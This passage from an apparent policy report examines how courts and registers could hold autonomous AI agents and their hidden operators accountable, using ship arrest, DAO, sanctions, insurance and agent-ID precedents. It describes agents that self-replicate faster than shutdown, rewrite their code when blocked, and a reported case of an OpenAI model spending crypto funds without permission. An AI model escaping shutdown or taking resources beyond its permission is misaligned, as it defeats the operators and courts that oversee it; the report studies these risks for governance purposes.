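1. The agent uses tools, but a sponsor pays for its accounts and computing.
2. The agent earns at least as much as it spends, but anyone who shuts down its host can stop it.
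3. The agent copies itself to new servers faster than others can shut the copies down.
4. The agent also changes its own code and methods when platforms block it or its income dries up.

As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no agent at the fourth level. Partial examples include Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents issue crypto tokens to pay their running costs and create successor agents. Most such projects depend on a single source of income, usually novelty coins, so a policy change by one platform could ruin them. Qu and colleagues also doubted that agents could earn a steady income, citing a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects. Models have improved much since then, so this is probably less of an obstacle now.

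*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, October 2026) still described an AI's full escape as hypothetical. The incidents that have made the news mostly involve known operators. In June, for example, an internal OpenAI model spent test tokens from a crypto wallet without permission, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). For now, a hidden operator is a more likely problem than an agent with no operator.

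### How a claimant arrests a ship

In an action *in rem*, Latin for "against the thing", the defendant is the ship. In the United States it works like this:

1. The claimant files a claim of a kind that attaches to the ship, such as collision damage or unpaid wages, and asks for a warrant.
2. A US marshal arrests the ship, and a custodian looks after it.
3. The claimant publishes a notice so that the owner and anyone else with an interest can appear.
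4. An owner who appears can get the ship back by providing security, such as a guarantee from an insurer. The case then continues against the security.
5. If nobody appears, the court can give judgment by default and sell the ship. The buyer takes it free of earlier claims.
6. The court pays the claims from the proceeds in order of priority, after the costs of keeping the ship under arrest.

When a ship is arrested, its owner usually comes forward because the ship earns nothing while it is held. Arrest therefore often reveals an owner whom the claimant could not otherwise have found.

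Countries disagree on who the real defendant is in a claim against a ship. In *The Malek Adhel* (1844), the US Supreme Court treated the ship itself as the offender and upheld its forfeiture because its captain had attacked other vessels, although the owners were innocent. In 1997 Britain's House of Lords decided that the action is really against the owner. For many claims, English law allows a ship to be arrested only if somebody who owned, chartered or controlled it would be personally liable. The American theory suits an AI agent without an operator better, because the claim does not depend on finding someone who is personally liable.

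### What could a court arrest?

Arresting a ship both stops it and secures an asset worth selling. An agent's money and computing are in different places, so a claimant would need separate orders to stop the agent and to secure its money.

| Asset | Who can carry out the order | What the claimant gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | The issuer | Money | The agent can exchange them within seconds |
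| Ether or bitcoin | Whoever has the wallet's keys | Money | Without the keys, nobody can move it |
| Hosting account | The hosting company | The agent stops there, and its logs survive | Copies may be running elsewhere |
| Domain name | The registrar or registry | Customers can't find the agent | A new name costs a few dollars |
| Hardware | Police or court officers | Evidence, and perhaps keys | It usually belongs to an innocent host |

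American law already allows actions *in rem* against some of these. Under a 1999 statute, a trademark owner can sue a domain name if the person who registered it can't be found, though the court can only cancel or transfer the name. The US government can bring a forfeiture case against cryptocurrency linked to certain crimes, but the shop could not bring one.

The shop could sue the unknown operator instead. In 2022 a New York court allowed LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange, to serve unidentified hackers by sending their wallet a token that linked to the court papers. The court also ordered a freeze on about $1.3 million in stablecoins.

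Speed and secrecy would matter more than in a ship arrest. An agent that noticed the lawsuit could turn its stablecoins into ether before the issuer read the order, so the shop should ask for a freeze before anything becomes public. It should also ask the hosting company to copy the server's memory before disconnecting the agent, because the copy may contain the keys to the ether. If the keys are in secure hardware, the copy won't reveal them, and the shop would collect at most $150,000 of its $400,000. Such hardware can prevent even the person who deployed an agent from extracting its keys, as Hu and Fangting (2026) explain in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design.

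If the ether moves, the shop can follow it on the public ledger and ask an exchange to block it. US financial regulation has concentrated on businesses where people swap ordinary money for cryptocurrency, according to the 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. But an agent may never need such a business, since some hosting and model providers accept cryptocurrency directly.

The German host has done nothing wrong, and its machine may also be running other customers' software, so a court should order it to isolate the agent's account rather than send officers to seize the machine. The shop should pay the host's costs, as a claimant pays a ship's custodian. This becomes impractical if the agent has spread across hundreds of small hosts in different countries, none of which knows what it is running.

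Hu and Fangting expect authorities to contain such agents rather than destroy them. Stablecoin issuers would freeze their funds, websites would delist them and data services would refuse to deal with them. Containment could make an agent unprofitable, but the agent would keep any ether in its wallet. If it stopped because it ran out of money, anyone could restart it years later by sending more.

### How a regulator served Ooki DAO

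In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, sued Ooki DAO, a defendant with no address. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through software on a blockchain, typically by voting with crypto tokens. In August 2021 the founders of the company bZeroX had handed control of its trading software to what became Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that they did this to escape regulation.

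The CFTC sent Ooki DAO the court papers through the help chat on its website and posted a notice in its online forum, where somebody soon acknowledged the lawsuit and discussed what to do next. The federal court in San Francisco approved this method in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service*. Four industry groups objected that Ooki DAO was a technology and could not be sued.

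The court disagreed in its *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). Token holders controlled the software through its administrator keys, and the CFTC sued them as a group for how they used it. The judge also had the CFTC serve the two founders, who held tokens. California's ordinary rule still required mailing the papers to the group's last known address. The group had no address, so the court used a catch-all rule, according to Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022). That rule requires a method reasonably calculated to give actual notice, according to Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022).

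Ooki DAO never appeared in court, and the CFTC won by default in June 2023. In its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), the court based its jurisdiction over the DAO on contacts with the United States as a whole. The DAO had offered its service to Americans, and token holders had voted while in the country. The penalty was $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations.

The *Judgment* (2023) permanently banned the DAO from trading and from registering with the CFTC. It also ordered any US web host or domain registrar with notice of the judgment to take down the DAO's trading pages and preserve the records. It did not order anyone to seize the DAO's treasury.

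The Danish shop could copy the method of service used against Ooki DAO, since an agent that sells software probably has a contact page. But Ooki DAO was an association because it had members who voted. An agent with no people behind it is not an association of any kind, so the shop would still have to name an unknown person as the defendant. The orders to web hosts and registrars are a more useful precedent, because those companies can comply even if the defendant never appears.

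Choosing the applicable law would also be harder than in an ordinary claim. For DAOs, HCCH mentions proposals to base the choice on the core developers' location, a clause in the code, or the country most closely connected to the DAO's activities. The developers' location can't be used if nobody knows who they are.

### Why sanctions could not reach Tornado Cash's code

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools users' funds so outsiders can't easily match deposits with withdrawals. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2022 the US Treasury put its website and 37 of its programs on the sanctions list, which prohibited Americans from dealing with them.

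Six users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). In 2020 the developers had permanently given up control of at least twenty of the programs, including the pools, so nobody could change or remove them. The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the court held that code nobody can own or control is not property.

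The lower court had found such an interest because the programs earned revenue for Tornado Cash's own DAO, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. It had also regarded the programs as a kind of contract. The appeals court answered that "there is no party with which to contract", as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Ending the Treasury Department’s Regulatory Overreach on Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash*.

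The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025. Prosecutors had more success against its developers. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges.

*Van Loon* would protect few AI agents. The ruling covers only the unchangeable programs, and an agent on a rented server is different because the host can disconnect it. The agent's coins can also have an owner, since whoever holds the keys can keep everyone else out. But the US government would have to show that a foreigner had an interest in the coins, which is difficult if it does not know who the operator is. Judge Willett suggested that Congress might update the statute. Even then, sanctions would only freeze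 the money, not compensate the shop.

### Could compulsory insurance work?

The 1992 convention on oil pollution from tankers lets victims claim compensation directly from the owner's insurer, so they don't have to find the owner. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance or another financial guarantee up to the owner's liability limit. The insurer can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the owner broke the terms of the policy, but it doesn't have to pay if the owner caused the spill deliberately. States must make sure that any tanker using their ports has this cover, whatever flag it flies.

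Hosting companies and exchanges could refuse any agent without an insurance certificate, as ports do with tankers. Insurers would want to know who the operator was before issuing one, so the requirement would also help prevent cases where no operator can be found, much as a register might. If the operator disappeared later, the insurance could continue for a while. Under the tanker convention, an insurer that wants to cancel a policy early must give the authorities three months' notice.

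Operators who want to stay hidden will not apply for insurance, and no sensible insurer would cover an agent without knowing who could stop it. Such operators would look for a host that asked no questions, just as the owners of the tanker Pablo operated it without a known insurer.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes making the operator liable at first, then gradually relying more on insurance and on collateral that agents post in cryptocurrency. Collateral can compensate victims even when nobody can identify the operator. But a $50,000 deposit would cover only an eighth of the Danish shop's $400,000 loss, and requiring the full amount would keep most small operators out of the market. Qu and colleagues would also consider requiring agents to carry insurance or post a bond. They would still hold the people who enable or profit from an agent liable, so that nobody could use the agent to avoid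 liability.

The backstop to tanker owners' insurance might work better when an agent's operator is unknown. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into an international fund, which compensates spill victims when the owner and insurer can't. The fund can pay even if nobody identifies the ship, as long as the claimant proves the oil came from a tanker. After the barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago in February 2024, the authorities could not at first find an owner or insurer, and the fund agreed to pay compensation.

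Governments could finance a similar fund for agents through a levy on developers and hosting companies. Careful companies would object to paying for damage by agents they had nothing to do with. The shop would also have to prove that an AI agent had broken into its computers, and the traces may look the same as a human hacker's.

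## Could AI agents have a nationality or a register of their own?

A government could set up a register of AI agents through ordinary legislation, and Estonia is preparing a limited one. A register would help people find out who is responsible for an agent that deals with them openly, but it would do little to identify an operator who wants to hide.

Giving an AI agent a nationality would achieve less than giving one to a ship. A ship's nationality determines which state has authority over it where no state has territory. An agent working online acts in places that already have governments, and they would not give up their authority because the agent had a foreign nationality. The agent's operator also has a nationality, so its home state can already regulate it and bring international claims on its behalf. The main proposals therefore concern registers.

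### What a register does

A register identifies a thing, records who is responsible for it, and lets the state grant a permission that it can later withdraw. For example, the police can use a number plate to find a car's keeper, and a car that loses its registration may not be driven on the road.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, traces the idea of registration to tax maps and to the surnames that the Qin dynasty imposed in the fourth century BC. Courts depend on registers as much as tax collectors do. Someone who wants to sue a company can find an address for the legal papers in the register instead of tracking down its shareholders.

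| Register | What it covers | Tie to the state | Who checks | Without registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | One hull | A genuine link, which each state largely defines for itself | Flag State, classification societies and port officials | The ship is usually stateless, and foreign warships may board it |
| Aircraft | One airframe | National law decides, and many states require a local owner or operator | The aviation authority, which also certifies that the aircraft is safe to fly | The aircraft may not fly internationally |
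| Satellites | One space object | The state must be a launching State | The registering government, with no international inspection | Launching States are still liable, but jurisdiction over the satellite is harder to establish |
| Companies | One legal person | Incorporation there, and usually a local address | The registrar, mainly on paper | The company generally does not exist, so the people behind it are liable |

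An agent has more in common with a company than with a ship. A company has no body, its founders can create it in an afternoon, and it can have hundreds of subsidiaries. But a company acts through people whom a court can question. A registrar of agents would also have to decide whether an agent is still the same one after a software update, a problem company registrars do not have.

### Hadfield's off-switch

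Hadfield proposes that governments require agents to have a public, lasting and traceable identity. If the law makes the user or the developer liable for what an agent does, its register entry would have to name that person or company so that anyone with a claim knows whom to sue.

People and businesses would be legally required to check the registration of any agent they deal with. Employers already have to check that a new employee is allowed to work in the country, and banks have to check that a company opening an account exists. If an agent broke the law or failed a safety requirement, the government could revoke its registration, and its customers and suppliers would have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch".

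The duty to check would be especially useful against foreign operators. Mexico cannot enforce an order against a company in Sweden, but it can fine a Mexican sawmill that trades with the company's unregistered agent. Hadfield makes this point about a register of the most advanced AI models, which she proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Buyers would have to check that register too, so a foreign developer would have to register in order to sell.

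"Off-switch" overstates the effect of revocation, because the program keeps running. An agent that depends on selling services would lose its income. An agent that already has money, or whose purpose is to break into computers, could continue until somebody disconnected its server.

Private companies could run registers. Hadfield objects that a private register binds only its members, but the victim of an agent may never have joined.

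### Three tiers of registration

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, would rely on incentives more than on duties. His framework has three tiers:

1. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that courts and regulators can see it.
2. Standard registration turns the agent into a new kind of legal object with defined attributes, and gives legal protections to those who register.
3. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which a program on a blockchain holds, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

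The incentive to register is limited liability, as in company law. Courts could disregard the limit if it were abused, as they sometimes do with companies. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and thinks the system could sustain itself without a government mandate.

Limited liability would give honest operators a reason to register, but victims might recover less of their losses. Suppose a registered agent had caused the Danish shop's $400,000 loss, and its operator had posted a $100,000 bond. If the operator's liability stopped at the bond, the shop would be $300,000 short unless insurance covered the rest. If the agent were unregistered but its operator were known, the shop could sue the operator for the whole amount. Limited liability therefore makes sense only if the bond or the insurance is large enough to cover the damage the agent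 could do.

### Identifiers and agent profiles

A register needs a way to link each entry to the software taking part in a transaction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) argues that training an agent to behave well cannot provide that link. Even a well-trained agent gives a shop no assurance that a human will answer for an illegal instruction. Chan and colleagues therefore propose systems outside the agent, which they call agent infrastructure.

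Part of this infrastructure would bind an agent, or a particular action, to a person or company. Another part would issue certificates stating, for example, which tools the agent can use and how much autonomy it has. The issuer could revoke these certificates. Agent IDs would distinguish one running copy from another and link each to its certificates. The proposal also includes separate channels to keep agents' online traffic apart from people's.

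Public identifiers could expose a great deal about the people behind agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design, from a workshop held that August, that would work somewhat like a number plate. An agent's operator would register with a third party and receive a pseudonym for the agent. A shop could see that the agent had a registered operator but not who it was. If the agent caused harm, the third party would disclose the operator's name through due legal process.

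The registry would also list the models the agent uses, the tests it has been through, the person it acts for, and what that person has authorised. A seller could ignore this information, check only that the pseudonym exists, or ask for particular details. Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme could begin with existing technical standards and would need no new law.

Businesses would accept optional checks more easily than a legal duty, but optional checks would weaken the off-switch, because a revoked agent could keep trading with anyone who didn't look. Elsewhere in the article, Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter identification for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. Requiring checks for a short list of such activities, while leaving them optional for buying groceries, would probably keep most of the benefit.

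### What governments have adopted

In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister announced official digital identities for AI agents. According to the Estonian Government's *Prime Minister Michal*, these are meant to give an agent limited powers, such as viewing data or making payments up to a set amount, instead of letting it do everything its owner can.

*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes an Estonian plan that is more modest than the legal rights for bots reported in some headlines. Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which works as an address and is not secret. An accountant who files a company's taxes logs in under her own code, and the tax office's system shows which powers the company has given her. When software does the same job through the owner's login, the system identifies only the owner. Under the design that Ilves describes, a person would get a second,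 linked code and could entrust it to any number of programs.

The government has since narrowed the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that at first only individuals will be able to register agents, one each. Companies, which run the agents that trade on a large scale, will have to wait. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. One of its managers said that a code does not make an agent secure without a way to log in and sign that is as strong as an Estonian ID card. Otherwise, a thief who took over an agent with broad powers could do much of what its owner can.

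Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026), although no ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. The decision was left to parliament. An Estonian authority could use the code to find out whom an agent represents, but a shop in Spain would have no duty to look it up.

China published a national standard on connections between AI agents in June 2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the standard has seven parts, including one on identity codes, and aims to create a single identity system for all agents. The standard is also meant to make it cheaper for agents from different suppliers to work together. China already had registers of algorithms and chatbots.

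In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa called for digital IDs for AI agents. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that he admitted federal agencies do not yet share a system for identifying agents. Industry bodies are working on parts of the problem. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) mentions GLEIF, the foundation behind the identifiers that companies use in financial markets, and FIDO, an alliance that sets standards for passwordless login.

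None of these schemes is an international register, and none gives agents a nationality.

### A registered agent buys timber abroad

Suppose Sweden and Mexico each have a register of the kind Hadfield proposes and have agreed to recognise each other's entries. A furniture company in Malmö uses an agent to buy wood. The agent runs on a server in Ireland and uses a Californian model.

1. **Registration.** The company enters the agent in the Swedish register, with an address for legal papers, a limit of €200,000 per order and a contact who can stop the agent at any hour. Swedish officials check that the company exists and controls the agent's digital signature.
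2. **Purchase.** The agent offers a sawmill in Durango €150,000 for pine. The sawmill's software checks the Swedish entry, finds that it is valid and covers the order, and keeps a record of the answer.
3. **Breach.** The agent finds a password in a shared document and uses it to read what the sawmill charges other customers. The sawmill's logs show the agent's signature, so the sawmill reports it to the Mexican authority.
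4. **Suspension.** The Mexican authority tells businesses in Mexico to stop dealing with the agent and sends the evidence to Sweden.
5. **Revocation.** Swedish officials hear the company's explanation and revoke the entry. Everyone who checks the register, in either country, now refuses new orders.

The Swedish register determines who the agent's operator is and whether the entry is valid. Mexico can bar the agent from its own market but cannot cancel the Swedish entry. Ireland and California have no part in the registration, although an Irish authority could order the data centre to disconnect the agent.

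The sawmill can identify the company from the register and sue it under the ordinary rules on jurisdiction and applicable law. Revocation should not cancel the pine order, because the sawmill might already have cut the wood and a company that regretted a purchase could otherwise benefit from its own agent's misconduct. A person in Malmö would have to take over the open orders.

The system could fail in two ways. If the sawmill checked the register only once a day, the agent could keep buying for hours after the revocation, so the sawmill has to check at each transaction. An agent could also use a stolen password without identifying itself. There is evidence in this example only because the agent used the same identity for the break-in and the purchase.

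### What counts as one agent?

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, compare agents to ships in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (2025). Ships carry transmitters that broadcast their identity, position and course, and the article suggests registries and unique IDs to make agents equally visible. But some tankers that evade sanctions broadcast false positions, so even for ships the system depends on captains reporting honestly.

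A ship also remains one object from launch to scrapyard. But an operator can copy an AI agent a thousand times, give each copy different instructions, replace the underlying model, and delete all the copies within hours. Hadfield and colleagues want an ID system that works for agents lasting 20 milliseconds or 20 years and records which agent descends from which. A government would first have to decide what each entry in a register covers.

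| One entry for each | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Few entries, and the developer is easy to find | Revocation would stop every customer's agents |
| Running copy | Shows exactly which program acted | Millions of entries, many of them out of date within seconds |
| Deployment, meaning one operator's agent for one purpose | Matches what the operator controls | Somebody must decide when a change requires a new entry |
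| Person or company | Simple, and survives any change of software | Revocation would stop all of that person's agents |

For companies, the deployment is probably the best unit to register. All copies would share one entry and one set of limits, and the operator would keep its own log of what each copy did. The copies must share a spending limit because if each of a thousand copies of the Swedish agent could spend €200,000, the company could spend €200 million. A daily limit on their combined spending would therefore be safer than a limit on each order.

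A new operator, a new purpose or higher limits should always require a new entry in the register. Model updates could follow the rule proposed earlier for ships' navigation software, under which each new version goes through a fixed set of tests before the register records it. If two companies merge their agents into one, both should be responsible for it until they agree otherwise and change the entry.

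Estonia's approach of linking a code to the person makes more sense for individuals, because few people will want to fill in a form every time they try a new assistant.

### Agents that nobody registers

An open-weight model is one that its developer has published for download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer cannot withdraw a downloaded copy, and the user can run it without any data centre operator knowing. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that uses such a model only internally should have to register it.

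Most agents that do business eventually need a bank, shop, hosting provider or payment company, and a government can require these businesses to check the agent's registration. But the businesses may not realise they are dealing with an agent. In *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore points out that some agents work inside the customer's own browser or app and may look exactly like the customer. A duty to check registration is hard to apply if an agent can avoid it by not disclosing that it is an agent.

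Loosemore would limit actions as well as check who is acting. If an agent declares itself, the service would verify who runs it and what the customer has allowed. With or without a declaration, the service would cap spending, ask the customer to confirm anything unusual or irreversible, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the result. A bank that asks for a fingerprint before a large transfer is protected even if it never learns whether a person or a program requested it.

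These limits protect customers from their own agents and from thieves. They wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because an intruder doesn't go through a checkout. Investigators traced OpenAI's agents to the company even though the agents weren't registered, but Hadfield and colleagues expect that later attacks could be harder to attribute.

### Would states compete with lax registers?

If a register charged fees and made few checks, operators would have the same reason to use it as shipowners have to use a flag of convenience. An agent could also change registers much faster than a ship, since it has no hull to survey.

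In Argentina, President Javier Milei's government has proposed a new companies law that would allow companies run by AI. The government hopes to attract AI ventures that would rather not answer to a regulator, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The bill would forbid public registries from issuing resolutions that restrict the law's provisions or attach conditions to them, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. A registrar who noticed a pattern of abuse might therefore be unable to tighten the requirements.

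States could require a genuine link between an agent and its register. The server's location, on which the digital flag state proposal relies, would be a poor link because the operator can change it in seconds. A better test would be whether the registering state can fulfil the purpose of a register. Someone in its territory should be able to receive legal papers, hand over the agent's logs and stop the agent, and should have enough money or insurance there to pay a judgment.

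The test would achieve little if other states had to accept every entry, as they must with ships after the *Saiga* judgment. European company law has a similar rule. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had avoided Denmark's minimum capital requirement by setting up a company in Britain, where it did no business, and wanted to open a branch in Denmark. The European Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register the branch, although it could still act against fraud.

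No treaty obliges states to accept foreign registrations of agents, so states can set conditions. Under mutual recognition, Mexico would accept entries in Sweden's register only while Sweden checked identities, answered requests for information and revoked registrations promptly. The EU already does something like this for people. Member states must accept one another's officially notified electronic IDs for public services, but only if the ID is secure enough for the service. Under a similar system for agents, Cybernetica's complaint about weak authentication would also matter abroad, because other states might not accept a weak Estonian agent code.

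If countries recognized foreign registrations only on certain conditions, operators would have a reason to avoid lax registers, as shipowners do because of port inspections. A cheap registration is worth little if banks in large markets refuse it. But a large country could misuse the power to refuse foreign registrations, for example to protect its own companies. Smaller countries would therefore have reason to want an agreement that lists the permitted grounds for refusal.

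### Should an agent be a legal person?

Registration does not make an agent a legal person, any more than it does a car. Some proposals would go further and let an agent own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

Hadfield thinks the law may well move in this direction, for the reasons that led it to recognise companies. Tracing every transaction back to an individual is expensive, and it may seem unreasonable to hold a person liable for acts nobody could have foreseen. If the agent itself could be sued, a supplier could collect from its assets. Hadfield adds that the agent would then need to have assets or insurance.

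Argentina's bill, which the government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026, is the most developed attempt. Companies run by AI would have to include the word "Automated" in their names, according to Marval. They could have human shareholders but would not need them. Milei argues that limited liability is a precondition for businesses in which AI exercises independent judgment, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

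The Next Web reports that under the bill, even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature. It would also need a human founder with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, and a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply. The governing party revived the Senate committee debate in August, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Senado*. A July proposal in Delaware would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

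The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that removing the accountable human creates a gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region. Milei answered that the Dutch state had given the company an army and the power to make treaties, whereas the Argentine state could dissolve an AI company, seize its assets or hold it liable.

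Milei is right about the historical difference, but his remedies assume that the company has assets a court can seize and that dissolving the company stops the agent. A court in Buenos Aires could dissolve the company while the program kept running in another country, and a copy could register under a new name the next day. Fear of prison and disgrace deters human directors even when their company is nearly bankrupt. An operator could also put its riskiest work into an automated company with almost no money. Hadfield and colleagues consider this evasion of liability a main danger, and doubt that personhood is necessary when tort, property and company law can already make people answer for their agents.

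Other critics object to the status itself. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wrote that agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. In ECIJA's *Milei’s proposal for companies without human staff* (2026), the lawyer Mauricio París argues against full legal personality for entities without consciousness, morality or the capacity to suffer. Ordinary companies have none of these either, so the objection cannot depend on consciousness alone. París could reply that ordinary companies have people behind them who have all three, but his objection would then depend on whether a responsible human remains.

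If agents turned out to have interests of their own, that would be a separate reason to consider personhood, though perhaps not a sufficient one. *Law-Following AI* observes that the law protects animals by imposing duties on humans.

Legal personhood is also the most likely way for an agent to acquire something close to a nationality. The International Court of Justice held in *Barcelona Traction* (1970) that normally only the country where a company was incorporated may bring claims on its behalf. An automated company registered in Buenos Aires would then be Argentine, wherever its servers were.

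Courts in most countries recognise foreign companies without asking who manages them, so automated companies formed under Argentina's law could do business in countries whose legislatures had never approved them. Those legislatures could require such companies to appoint a local human representative and carry insurance before doing business there. The companies would be identifiable by the word "Automated" in their names.
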